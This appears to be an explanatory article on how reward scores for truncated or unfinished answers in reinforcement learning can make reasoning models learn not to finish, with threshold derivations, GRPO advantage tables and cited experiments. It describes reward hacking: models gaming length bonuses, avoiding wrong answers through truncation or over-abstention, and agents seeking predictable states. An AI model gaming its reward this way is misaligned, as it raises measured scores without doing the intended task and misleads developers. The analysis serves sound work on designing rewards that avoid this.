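# Reward floors and truncated answers: how penalties for wrong answers can teach reasoning models not to finish

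## How reasoning models are trained on answers that may be cut off

Reasoning models are language models that write out long working before they give an answer. Developers make them from ordinary language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. In mathematics and programming, a short program can do the scoring by comparing an answer with the known solution or running code against tests. Practitioners call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as a cycle of sampling several answers to each question, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating.

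A model's attempt at a problem can run to tens of thousands of words, and each one uses computing time, so the training software sets a maximum length. An attempt that reaches the maximum is cut off, often before it gives an answer. Developers must then decide how much reward to give an attempt that has no answer. If they give it more than they give a wrong answer, training can favour attempts that never reach an answer.

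### One problem, one training step

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. The task is to count the ordered pairs of integers (x, y), both from −100 to 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so the solutions lie on two lines, with 51 on one and 67 on the other. Both lines include (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

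A training step begins when the software gives the model this problem as a prompt and samples several attempts, called rollouts. The model produces each rollout one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At every position, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is why the same prompt yields different rollouts.

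The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which has no visible text. When the software draws this token, the rollout ends. Otherwise, generation continues until the rollout reaches the token limit, its maximum length, and the software cuts it off. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses *truncated* to mean that a rollout has no end-of-sequence token within the maximum length. Since the end-of-sequence token has a probability like any other token, training can make stopping at a given point more or less likely, just as it can with a step of algebra.

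A real training step repeats this for many problems at once. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step, 512 in all. They limited each rollout to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that, and they attribute a jump in the length and quality of the model's responses to the increase. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also uses 16 rollouts per problem, with a limit of 20,480 tokens.

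Many runs use much tighter limits, because generating the rollouts is often the slowest part of training. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, compared a run with a limit of about 16,000 tokens throughout with one that started at about 8,000 and switched to 16,000 later. Both reached the same accuracy, and the second saved roughly 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps. However, the models they started from write more than 10,000 tokens on an average AIME problem, and about 40% of their mathematics model's early rollouts hit the 8,000-token limit.

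The truncation rate, which is the share of rollouts that hit the limit, also depends on how hard the problems are. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes training a small model on logic puzzles with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Before training, the limit cut off 25% of the model's responses to easy puzzles and 90% to hard ones. Truncation is therefore most common on the problems where a finished answer would be least likely to be right.

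### Four ways a rollout can end

After a rollout stops, a checking program looks for a final answer in it. The model is usually asked to put its answer in a box, which is mathematical typesetting markup that a simple text search can find. DAPO also rewrote its training problems so that every answer was an integer, which leaves the checker little room for error. On the AIME problem, the checker compares the contents of the box with 117. There are four possible outcomes.

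| Outcome | What ended the rollout | What the checker finds | Example on the AIME problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | End-of-sequence token | An answer that matches | A boxed 117 |
| Finished but wrong | End-of-sequence token | An answer that does not match | A boxed 118, from counting (0, 0) twice |
| Truncated | Token limit | Usually no answer | The text breaks off after the counts 51 and 67 |
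| Ended early without an answer | End-of-sequence token | No answer | The text factors the equation and stops |

A rollout with either of the first two outcomes contains a finished answer. An unfinished answer is any output without a final answer that the checker can grade, whether the software cut it off or the model stopped early. The boundary depends a little on the checker, since a rollout that gives 117 in plain text without a box counts as unfinished if the checker grades only boxed answers.

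A rollout may box an answer and then hit the limit while double-checking it. Developers differ in how they score this. In *A-RSI* (2026), which trains a model on images and text, such a rollout incurs the same stopping penalty as one with no boxed answer. In *FrogNano* (2026), which covers a small coding agent, an agent that has solved its task when it runs out of tokens, turns or time still receives half the full reward.

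Most truncated rollouts, though, contain no answer to grade. The example in the table needed one more addition and one more subtraction to reach 117, but it might instead have ended at 118 or repeated itself for another 10,000 tokens. The checker cannot determine which would have happened.

### The score for no answer

The reward for a finished answer comes from comparing it with the solution. If the answer is cut off, there is nothing to compare, so it gets a default reward that someone wrote into the code.

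The default often comes from a catch-all clause. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives 1 for a correct output and 0 for one that is incorrect or that the checker cannot parse. He et al. also give a truncated rollout 0, and they point out that this applies even if the full version would have been correct. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses the same rule deliberately to shorten responses, giving 1 for answers that are both correct and within a length threshold and 0 for everything else.

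Other recipes, such as *DAPO*, use a basic rule that awards 1 when the answer matches and −1 otherwise. *DAPO* gives truncated rollouts a punitive reward by default. *ReSPO* (2026) starts from the same two values, and in its larger runs also subtracts a length penalty that grows to 1 at the token limit.

Developers choose how to score wrong and unfinished answers, since the mathematics of the task doesn't determine the scores. A plain catch-all score of 0 or −1 treats both the same, but the scores can differ when a developer sets them separately. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on training agents to behave safely, assigns a flat −0.5 to any rollout that fails to reach its stopping condition and grades complete rollouts against a rubric. *Honesty over Accuracy* raises the penalty for an unparsable response along with the penalty for a wrong answer, so that training can distinguish the two.

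Even a default that scores unfinished answers the same as wrong ones can penalise sound reasoning solely for its length, as the DAPO paper notes. In the AIME example, the factorisation and both counts were right, but a low score trains the model away from them along with everything else in the rollout.

### From reward to update

The reward does not act on the model directly. Most of the recipes above use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that first compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same prompt. If a prompt has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

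$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread.

In the basic version, every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of each token in the context where it occurred, which makes that rollout and others like it more likely, and a negative advantage lowers those probabilities. The algorithm also caps how much a single update gains from changing any one probability. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group about which rollout was better.

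So the effect of a reward of 0 depends on the group's average reward. A rollout that scores 0 becomes more likely if its group averages −0.5 and less likely if the group averages 0.5.

(A warning about vocabulary: the cap on the update goes by the name of clipping, and so, in some papers, does truncation. He and colleagues use "clip ratio" for the truncation rate. The training logs described in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, contain both a "clipped_ratio" for truncated rollouts and a "clip_ratio" for capped updates. The same software has a default token limit of 256, far too short for most competition problems, so a user who forgets to change it will see a good deal of the former.)

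The early part of the Skywork run gives a picture of what a default can do. There a correct answer earned 1, and wrong and truncated ones earned 0. A truncated rollout could never beat its group's mean under that table, and it fell below the mean whenever the group contained a correct answer. During the first 100 steps the truncation rate dropped sharply and the average reward climbed. Over the same steps, the accuracy of the rollouts that did finish fell sharply, and it began to recover only afterwards. He and colleagues explain this by writing the expected reward on a problem as a product:

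expected reward = (probability of not being truncated) × (accuracy of the rollouts that are not truncated)

Either factor can raise the total. In that run, the first gains came from fitting answers under the limit, and later gains came from better answers. Training happened to encourage finishing, because an unfinished answer could never score higher than another answer.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) gives an example. It reproduced an earlier proposal that added a bonus to the correctness reward, proportional to the length of the response. The idea was presumably that longer reasoning tends to be better. Responses grew so fast that by step 54 of training, 52.9% of them were truncated. The model could reliably collect the bonus by writing more, whether or not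 the extra text led to a solution.

Developers train reasoning models with simple checkers partly to prevent reward hacking. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network to score reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit such scorers during long training runs. A rule that compares a boxed number with the correct answer, such as 117, is much harder to fool. But the rule protects only the part of the reward that depends on this comparison, and the default reward for unfinished answers does not depend on it.

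A model can learn to leave its answers unfinished without any motive to dodge the question. The update raises the probability of any rollout that scored above its group's average, whether it rambled into the token limit by accident or found an elegant proof. But the behaviour has to appear in the samples before training can reinforce it. Clay and colleagues showed this by rewarding models only for producing a particular film quotation. One model produced it about 3.5% of the time before training and learned it after a plateau of 40 steps. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. At the truncation rates in the Skywork and logic-puzzle runs, training has plenty of truncated rollouts to reinforce from the first step if the rewards favour them.

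Suppose a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and a truncated rollout 0. If more than half of the model's finished answers to a problem are wrong, finishing scores below 0 on average, which is worse than running into the token limit. Training can then make rollouts without an answer more common.

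## When an unfinished answer scores more than a wrong one

The break-even point of one half comes from a short calculation that works for any set of scores. Let a correct answer score +1, a wrong answer −λ and an unfinished answer τ, where λ ≥ 0 and τ can be positive, negative or zero. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given problem correctly if it finishes.

### The completion threshold

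A finished answer earns 1 with probability p and −λ with probability 1 − p. Its expected reward is

$$p - \lambda(1 - p) = (1 + \lambda)p - \lambda$$

An unfinished answer earns τ whatever p is. Finishing has the higher expected reward when (1 + λ)p − λ is greater than τ, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{\lambda + \tau}{1 + \lambda}$$

The right-hand side is the completion threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, derive it for models that may answer "I don't know" for a score of 0, in which case it is λ/(1 + λ). The same rule can be used to find the penalty that produces a desired threshold. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose instructing models in tests to answer only if they are more than t confident, because they lose t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. For t = 0.75, the penalty is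 3 points, and substituting λ = 3 into λ/(1 + λ) gives the same threshold, 3/4.

| Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Completion threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| +1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1/3 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1/4 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are the plain catch-all defaults, which give wrong and unfinished answers the same score. Any chance of being right then makes finishing worthwhile. If unfinished answers score less than wrong ones, the formula gives a negative number, and finishing is better even when the answer is certain to be wrong.

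It helps to write the threshold without fixing the correct score at 1. If the scores for correct, wrong and unfinished answers are c, w and u, finishing pays when

$$p > \frac{u - w}{c - w}$$

This fraction measures how far the unfinished score lies along the range from the wrong score to the correct one. Adding the same amount to all three scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves it unchanged. Scores of +2, 0 and +1 for correct, wrong and unfinished answers include no penalty, yet they give the same threshold, 1/2, as scores of +1, −1 and 0. A wrong-answer score of −1 creates no incentive to leave answers unfinished if unfinished answers also score −1. The incentive depends on the order of the scores and the gaps between them, not on whether any one score is negative.

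When a reward adds several terms together, it can be hard to see how unfinished answers rank against finished ones. *RUBAS* gives unfinished rollouts a flat −0.5. It also subtracts 0.6 from the rubric score of a finished rollout whose final response contains no reasoning, a penalty meant to stop models from dropping their reasoning as a shortcut to passing the safety criteria. If such a rollout has a rubric score below 0.1, its total is below −0.5, which is less than it would have received if unfinished.

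### Why the incentive falls on hard problems

Because p varies from problem to problem, the same scores can favor finishing on some problems and not finishing on others. With λ = 1 and τ = 0, an unfinished answer scores 0. Finishing earns an average of 0.8 on a problem the model gets right 90% of the time, but −0.8 on one it gets right 10% of the time.

Hard problems also tend to have the highest truncation rates, so unfinished answers are most common where training rewards them most. These are also the problems where a model has the most left to learn. A model improves on a problem when its samples include some correct answers to reinforce, and an unfinished rollout can't supply one. If training makes unfinished rollouts more common before p has risen, it loses some of the samples that could have raised p.

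### What the formula assumes

The formula compares two averages, but training acts on the difference only under some further conditions. The first is that the model's behaviour can track p, which doesn't require an explicit estimate of p. If the finished rollouts for one prompt average less than τ, the unfinished ones score better, and the update favours them on that prompt. But for the habit to carry over to new hard problems, the model's internal state must distinguish them from easy ones. A model that could not tell them apart would respond to its average accuracy over the whole training set, and with λ = 1 and τ = 0, an average above one half would push it towards finishing everything. He, He and colleagues similarly warn in their derivation that a trained model may optimise imperfectly and that its uncertainty may not match its real chance of being right.

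Unfinished answers must also occur often enough for training to reinforce them, as they did early in the Skywork and logic-puzzle runs.

In some unfinished rollouts, the model repeats a phrase or passage until the software cuts it off. In others, the text stays coherent but each verification leads to another. *MR. Judge* (2025), a paper on training a model to evaluate other models' responses to images and text, lists repetition and never-ending reasoning as the two main failures among outputs that earned no credit for format. A rollout can also reach an answer and then continue because the model never generates the end-of-sequence token. A reward that checks only for that token scores all three cases alike, though they look quite different to a reader.

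In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a reward that penalised short wrong answers more than long ones. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. The word "alternatively", which they used as a rough sign that the model was trying another approach, became less frequent. The penalty for exceeding the length limit was as large as the penalty for the worst wrong answer, so a long wrong answer scored higher than a truncated one. The experiment still shows that repetition is an easy way for a model to lengthen its responses when longer ones score higher.

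The formula also assumes that the model chooses between finishing and never finishing, but a model partway through a problem may do better by working longer. Suppose, again with λ = 1 and τ = 0, that an answer given now would be right 40% of the time, for an expected reward of −0.2. If the model continues, it has a 70% chance of finishing before the limit, and the answers it finishes are right 60% of the time. Continuing then has an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. It also solves slightly more problems, 42% against 40%, although it leaves 30% of answers unfinished. Longer answers and more truncation can therefore come from a model that is getting better at the task, so the truncation rate alone is not enough to tell whether a model is improving or avoiding wrong answers.

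### Experiments with "I don't know"

The best evidence that training follows such a threshold comes from models that can decline to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 80,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The prompt allowed the response "I don't know", which scored 0. The experimenters repeated the training with λ at 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, keeping other settings the same apart from small adjustments at λ = 0.

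With no penalty, the model almost always answered and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ at 1, 2 or 5, where the thresholds are 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6, wrong answers fell below 2%. Under the same scoring, the models declined about 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, as the formula predicts. A similar experiment on competition mathematics showed a weaker pattern. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from nearly none to 34%.

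The heavier penalties show that p changes during training, and that the order of events matters. At λ = 10, abstention on the easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. At λ = 20, the model ended up declining every puzzle. The threshold at λ = 20 is 20/21, or about 95%. The λ = 10 model was right more than 99% of the time when it answered, so a comparable model would have gained by answering some puzzles even under the heavier penalty. Training seems to have gotten stuck on the safe response, which the formula alone would not predict.

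The knights-and-knaves runs also contained truncated rollouts, which scored −1.5λ in total, less than a wrong answer. Answering "I don't know" scored more than a wrong answer. "I don't know" became common, and outputs that the checker could not parse, including truncated ones, fell to almost none.

He, He and colleagues trained a single model to follow whatever threshold the prompt requested. As they raised the requested accuracy from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. On AIME problems, moderate targets removed many wrong answers and hardly any correct ones, which is good evidence that a model's behaviour can track p. The tracking was rough, though, because accuracy reached only 81% when the prompt requested 90%, and it appeared only after they changed how the algorithm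 normalises rewards within a group.

Models needed training to develop these habits. *Honesty over Accuracy* also stated the penalties in prompts to 11 existing models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On grade-school mathematics, they almost never declined to answer, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. Some did abstain more on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from about 5% to 21%. A reward table shapes a model mainly through training updates, so a model that is never told the scoring can still learn not to finish.

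"I don't know" is a short phrase that the prompt suggests, and a single sampled example gives training something definite to reinforce. To be truncated, a model must generate thousands of tokens without ending the rollout. The experiments support the reasoning behind the threshold, but they do not show that training would discover truncation as readily as abstention.

### The reward for Phi-4-reasoning-plus

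*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the complete reward function for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in April 2025. This reward function is a good test case because its scores for wrong and unfinished answers overlap.

A correct answer scores 1.0 at any length up to 25,600 tokens, after which its score slides down to 0.5 at the limit of 31,744. A wrong answer scores −1.0 at zero length and rises to −0.5 at 3,702 tokens, where it stays. The stated purpose is to encourage concise correct answers while "provoking it to think more when the answer is incorrect". Between zero and 3,702 tokens, a wrong answer of length L scores

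$$-0.5 - 0.25\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{3702}\right)$$

A response without an end-of-sequence token scores −0.5 regardless of its content. An unfinished answer therefore scores higher than a wrong answer shorter than 3,702 tokens and the same as a longer one. The completion threshold depends on how long the finished answer would be.

| Length of the finished answer | Score if wrong | Completion threshold |
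|---|---|---|
| Near 0 tokens | −1.0 | 1/4 |
| 925 tokens | −0.93 | About 22% |
| 1,851 tokens | −0.75 | 1/7 |
| 2,777 tokens | −0.57 | About 5% |
| 3,702 tokens or more | −0.5 | 0 |

The model must also place its reasoning between a pair of thinking tags, and missing or misused tags score −1.0. If the limit cuts off a rollout in the middle of its reasoning, the rollout lacks both an end-of-sequence token and a closing tag. Abdin and colleagues do not specify whether it then scores −0.5 for the missing token or −1.0 for the missing tag. If it scores −1.0, no finished answer with valid tags scores less, and the incentive not to finish disappears for most truncated rollouts. The thresholds in the table hold only if the −0.5 takes precedence, or for rollouts that close their reasoning properly and then fail to stop.

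Two other terms matter less. The final reward multiplies all these scores by 8/13, which shrinks the gaps between them but doesn't change the thresholds. It also includes a separate penalty for repeated five-word sequences, with a weight of 1/13. A truncated rollout that only repeated a long sentence would get a repetition penalty of about 1, which lowers its total from −0.31 to about −0.38. The threshold against a very short answer then drops from 1/4 to 3/16. Looping therefore scores somewhat lower than endless rechecking, but still higher than a quick wrong answer.

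Even on the reading least favourable to the reward, the incentive not to finish applies only to answers that would take up less than 12% of the allowed length, so the table mainly discourages quick guesses. A wrong answer at 3,702 tokens scores at least as much as an unfinished rollout that runs to the limit of 31,744. Beyond 3,702 tokens, any chance of being right makes finishing the better option.

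### What happened in the Phi-4 run

Abdin and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on mathematics problems, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts for each. They released the version from step 90 (after about 6,000 problems), which had the best score on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 63.1% to 78.0%, and responses across their reasoning tests became about 1.5 times as long.

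Over the first 125 updates, incorrect responses lengthened faster than correct ones. As training went on, more rollouts reached the token limit and the reward levelled off. The paper links the two, explaining that a model that uses up all its tokens cannot correct a wrong answer and put the new one in a box.

So the run has two symptoms one would expect from an incentive not to finish, but the authors explain the lengthening differently. They think the reward encourages the model to think more when an answer is wrong, and they regard the longer responses as desirable. They never suggest that the model learned to truncate its answers to get a higher reward. The gain in accuracy supports their explanation, as does the strong correlation they report between response length and AIME score during training.

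The paper's explanation also has a gap. The score for a wrong answer stops rising at 3,702 tokens, so it cannot directly reward wrong answers for growing longer than that. Longer reasoning may have been rewarded because it was right more often, since a correct answer scores 1.5 points more than a long wrong one before weighting. The paper's method of sorting responses may also contribute. If truncated rollouts count as incorrect, as the paper's account implies, then any general lengthening moves the longest rollouts into the incorrect group and raises that group's average length. The training objective also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so the same negative advantage pushes down each token of a 30,000-token rollout a tenth as hard as each token of a 3,000-token one, which lets long failures persist.

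There are too many possible causes for the training curves to show which one was at work. The arithmetic does show an inversion in the reward table, at least for short answers, but whether it affected the released model is unknown.

### The missing experiment

Truncation can increase even when an unfinished answer scores no more than a wrong one. Yeo and colleagues trained two models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which puts the threshold at 0. Both models wrote increasingly long responses until they reached the limit of their 16,000-token window, and training accuracy fell as a result. The share of responses over the limit levelled off below 100%, which they take as a sign that exceeding it had begun to count against a response.

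*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reports something similar in a comparison of GRPO with a simpler method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. The GRPO models reasoned at greater length, and 1.3–10.3% of their test responses hit a 4,352-token cap, compared with at most 3.3% for the simpler method. A response that hit the cap counted as wrong. A bonus for length can also increase truncation directly, as in the run from *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, where heavy truncation badly hurt performance. A developer who sees the truncation rate rising should check whether unfinished answers score more than wrong ones, but the rise alone is weak evidence that the scoring is the cause.

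An experiment could separate these causes by changing only the gap between λ and τ for truncated rollouts. No such published experiment has turned up, and the nearest ones each vary something else. The logic-puzzle runs changed λ, but the score for truncation moved with it and always stayed below the score for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Jha et al., 2026) fixed the score for a wrong answer at −1 and varied the score for an explicit abstention, rather than for truncation, from −0.95 to 0.3, which moves the threshold from 2.5% to 65%.

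Yeo and colleagues report the closest result on response length. Two of their runs differed only in the score for a correct answer. In both, a very short wrong answer scored −10, a wrong answer close to the limit scored about 0, and a truncated one scored −10. A very short correct answer scored 10 in the first run and 6 in the second. Stopping early therefore had a positive expected reward when the probability of being correct, p, was above 1/2 in the first run and above 5/8 in the second, and the second run produced longer responses. Yeo and colleagues call this "trained risk aversion" and describe it in terms of how confident the model must be before it benefits from ending its reasoning. The completion threshold follows the same logic, but in these runs the alternative that scored better was a late wrong answer, not truncation.

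A small laboratory could run the direct test, since each of the competition-mathematics runs in *Honesty over Accuracy* used a single machine with four or eight graphics processors. The laboratory would train the same model on the same problems with the same token limit, fix the score for a wrong answer at −1 and vary only the score for truncation. With that score at 0, the threshold account predicts extra truncation on problems that the model solves less than half the time. At −0.5, it predicts extra truncation only on problems that the model solves less than a quarter of the time, and at −1 it predicts none. If truncation rose by the same amount in all three runs, something else would be causing it.

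## How comparison within a group turns a score gap into training pressure

The completion threshold compares long-run averages, but GRPO calculates advantages from one small group of rollouts at a time. A gap between the wrong score and the unfinished score therefore affects training through the group's mean and standard deviation. The example below uses a group of eight and the population standard deviation, which divides by 8. Software that divides by 7 gets advantages about 6% smaller, with the same signs.

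### When no rollout is correct

Suppose six of the eight rollouts finish with a wrong answer and score −1, while the other two hit the token limit and score 0. The mean is −0.75. The wrong answers lie 0.25 below it and the truncated rollouts 0.75 above it, so the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6 \times 0.25^2 + 2 \times 0.75^2}{8}} \approx 0.433$$

Dividing by 0.433 gives each wrong answer an advantage of −0.58 and each truncated rollout an advantage of +1.73. The update makes the truncated rollouts more likely, although no rollout in the group solved the problem.

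Making the penalty very small does not avoid this. If the penalty is −0.01 instead of −1, the mean becomes −0.0075 and the standard deviation 0.00433. The deviations from the mean and the standard deviation that divides them are both a hundredth of what they were, so the advantages are still −0.58 and +1.73.

*EchoSpec* (2026), which covers the training of search agents, proves this for any group in which k rollouts abstain for a score of 0 and the rest are wrong. The algebra is the same for truncated rollouts. In a group of size G,

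$$A_{\text{unfinished}} = +\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

The penalty λ appears in neither expression. Dividing by the standard deviation has removed its size and kept only the fact that it exists.

The push on each truncated rollout is strongest when truncation is rare. One truncated rollout in a group with seven wrong answers gets +2.65, while six truncated rollouts in a group with two wrong answers get +0.58 each. If all eight rollouts are truncated, their scores are equal and the group produces no update. The group also contains no finished answer that training could reinforce, so it can't push the model back towards finishing.

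With a zero floor, the six wrong answers score 0, like the truncated ones, and the group produces no update.

A training run in *EchoSpec* suggests how much the cancelled penalty can matter. With λ = 0.1, the completion threshold is 1/11, so a model should abstain only when its chance of being right is below about 9%. Under standard GRPO, the agent was declining 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation kept the penalty's size in the update and restored steady control over abstention.

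The cancellation can affect any small reward term in groups where every rollout fails. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on text-based household tasks and added a small reward for better predictions of what the agent would observe next. Varying the reward's weight tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, barely changed the size of the largest advantages, and every run ended with a success rate of 1% or less. The agents had learned to stay where observations were easy to predict. When Wang stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the final success rate was 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary training without the prediction reward. These agents were not gaining reward by being truncated, and the software normalised over individual steps instead of whole rollouts. But removing that division was the only change, so the experiment is good evidence that normalisation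 can turn a tiny reward into a dominant one.

### When one rollout is correct

Now let one of the wrong answers be right. The group has one correct answer (+1), five wrong answers (−1) and two truncated rollouts (0). Its mean is −0.5 and its standard deviation 0.707, which gives these advantages:

| Outcome | Wrong answers score −1 | Wrong answers floored at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.12 | +2.65 |
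| Wrong | −0.71 | −0.38 |
| Truncated | +0.71 | −0.38 |

Training now reinforces the correct answer most, but it also reinforces the two truncated rollouts. With the floor, the truncated rollouts fall below the new mean of 0.125, so training discourages them instead. It also reinforces the correct answer more strongly, since that is then the only rollout above the mean.

A truncated rollout gains probability whenever its score exceeds the group mean. With scores of +1, −1 and 0, that mean is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size, as *TIAR* (2026) notes in a study of abstention. So the update reinforces truncation when the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones. For a general penalty λ, the condition is

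$$n_{\text{correct}} < \lambda \, n_{\text{wrong}}$$

Equivalently, the share of correct answers among the finished rollouts is below λ/(1 + λ). This is the same completion threshold as before, but with the accuracy in one small sample in place of p.

If the model is right 60% of the time and λ = 1, finishing is better on average, but small groups vary by chance. Among six finished rollouts, wrong answers will outnumber correct ones about 18% of the time, and training will favor the truncated rollouts in those groups.

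*CoRPO* (2025) argues that a failed attempt should never receive a positive advantage merely for being less bad than the rest of its group. It says this is common early in training and on hard tasks, where most rollouts fail and the mean is low. *TruthRL* (2025) uses this effect deliberately to teach models to admit ignorance. When abstentions and wrong answers both scored −1, abstention quickly fell almost to zero. When abstentions scored 0, the model kept abstaining, increasingly often over training on one group of questions and less and less often on another. Whether the effect helps depends on which outcome gets the middle score. An honest "I don't know" may deserve a higher score than a wrong answer, but running out of tokens is no reason to give a rollout that higher score.

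### How a small penalty becomes a large one

The size of the penalty matters in mixed groups because they contain three different scores, so the division no longer cancels out the penalty's size. The next table gives the advantage of each truncated rollout in groups of eight, where two rollouts are truncated and six are finished.

| Correct answers among the six finished | λ = 1 | λ = 0.01 | Floor at 0 |
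|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | +1.73 | No update |
| 1 | +0.71 | −0.36 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.30 | −0.56 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.76 | −0.77 |
| 4 | −0.30 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| 5 | −0.71 | −1.28 | −1.29 |
| 6 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

A penalty of 0.01 behaves almost like a floor except in the top row, where no answer is correct and it behaves like a penalty of 1. On hard problems, most groups fall in that row. Take a problem that the model gets right 10% of the time when it finishes. The completion threshold for λ = 0.01 is about 1%, so finishing has the higher expected reward. But 53% of these groups contain no correct answer, and each truncated rollout in them gets an advantage of +1.73. Averaged over all possible groups, a truncated rollout's advantage is about +0.73. This average turns negative only once the model is right about 22% of the time, so normalisation has in effect raised the threshold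 from 1% to 22%. That may partly explain why the agent in *EchoSpec* abstained so much more than its penalty implied.

Without the division, the average advantage on the 10% problem would be negative, about −0.07, as the expected rewards imply. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, propose removing the division on related grounds, because it gives extra weight to problems where nearly all rollouts score the same. The all-wrong group with λ = 0.01 is an extreme case, since dividing by 0.00433 multiplies every deviation by about 231.

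Removing the division has drawbacks, though. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that it acts as an adaptive step size, adjusting how far the model moves on each problem. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. With the division, 76% of responses had the right format, averaged over five runs. Without it, none did, although accuracy was nearly the same. Removing the division also makes the pressure proportional to the penalty, but training still favors truncated rollouts over wrong answers. In the first group of eight, subtracting the mean alone gives the truncated rollouts +0.75 and the wrong answers −0.25.

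### Why zero matters only as a default

Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, changes neither the advantages nor the completion threshold. The constant raises the mean by the same amount as each score, and the multiplier scales the standard deviation and each score's distance from the mean by the same factor. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives a short proof that the advantages don't change in either case. Together, these two facts explain why the penalty disappeared from the all-wrong groups. A group with only two distinct scores gives the same advantages whatever those scores are, as long as their order is the same. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) makes this point about a format bonus.

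In the mixed group, scores of +2 for correct rollouts, 0 for wrong ones and +1 for truncated ones therefore still give advantages of +2.12, −0.71 and +0.71. Because none of these scores is negative, a floor at zero would not change them, and training would go on reinforcing truncation.

Lowering the truncated rollouts to −1 instead, while leaving the wrong answers at −1, gives advantages of +2.65, −0.38 and −0.38, the same as the floor produced. The floor helps because it closes the gap between wrong and unfinished answers, which it does only because unfinished answers so often receive 0 by default.

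Because all answers in a group are compared with the same mean, changing the score for one kind of answer also changes the advantage of the others. *TIAR* raised the reward for abstaining on hard questions, which lifted the group mean and reduced the advantage of correct answers in the same groups. Compared with fixed scores of +1, 0 and −1, accuracy fell by 0.76 points, while the paper's measure of abstention improved by 0.15 points.

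### What dynamic sampling removes

*DAPO* discards any group in which all or none of the rollouts are correct, and keeps sampling new problems until the batch is full. This method, called dynamic sampling, is meant to make training more efficient. When every answer scores either +1 or −1, all the scores in a discarded group are the same, so the group would contribute nothing to training. Adding dynamic sampling as the last step of the recipe raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%, and the extra sampling added little to the total training time.

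Once unfinished answers have their own score, even a group without a correct answer produces a training signal, but only about whether to finish. Dynamic sampling removes this signal by dropping the group with six wrong answers and two truncated ones from the update. The group with one correct answer stays in, and its truncated rollouts still get an advantage of +0.71.

How much protection dynamic sampling gives depends on the penalty. In a group of eight with at least one correct answer and one truncated rollout, at most six answers can be wrong. Truncation is then reinforced only if 1 < 6λ, so dynamic sampling prevents this reinforcement when the penalty is 1/6 or less. With 16 rollouts, the limit is 1/14. At λ = 1, the cases in the second and third rows of the earlier table still occur, and they are the common ones on problems that the model solves occasionally.

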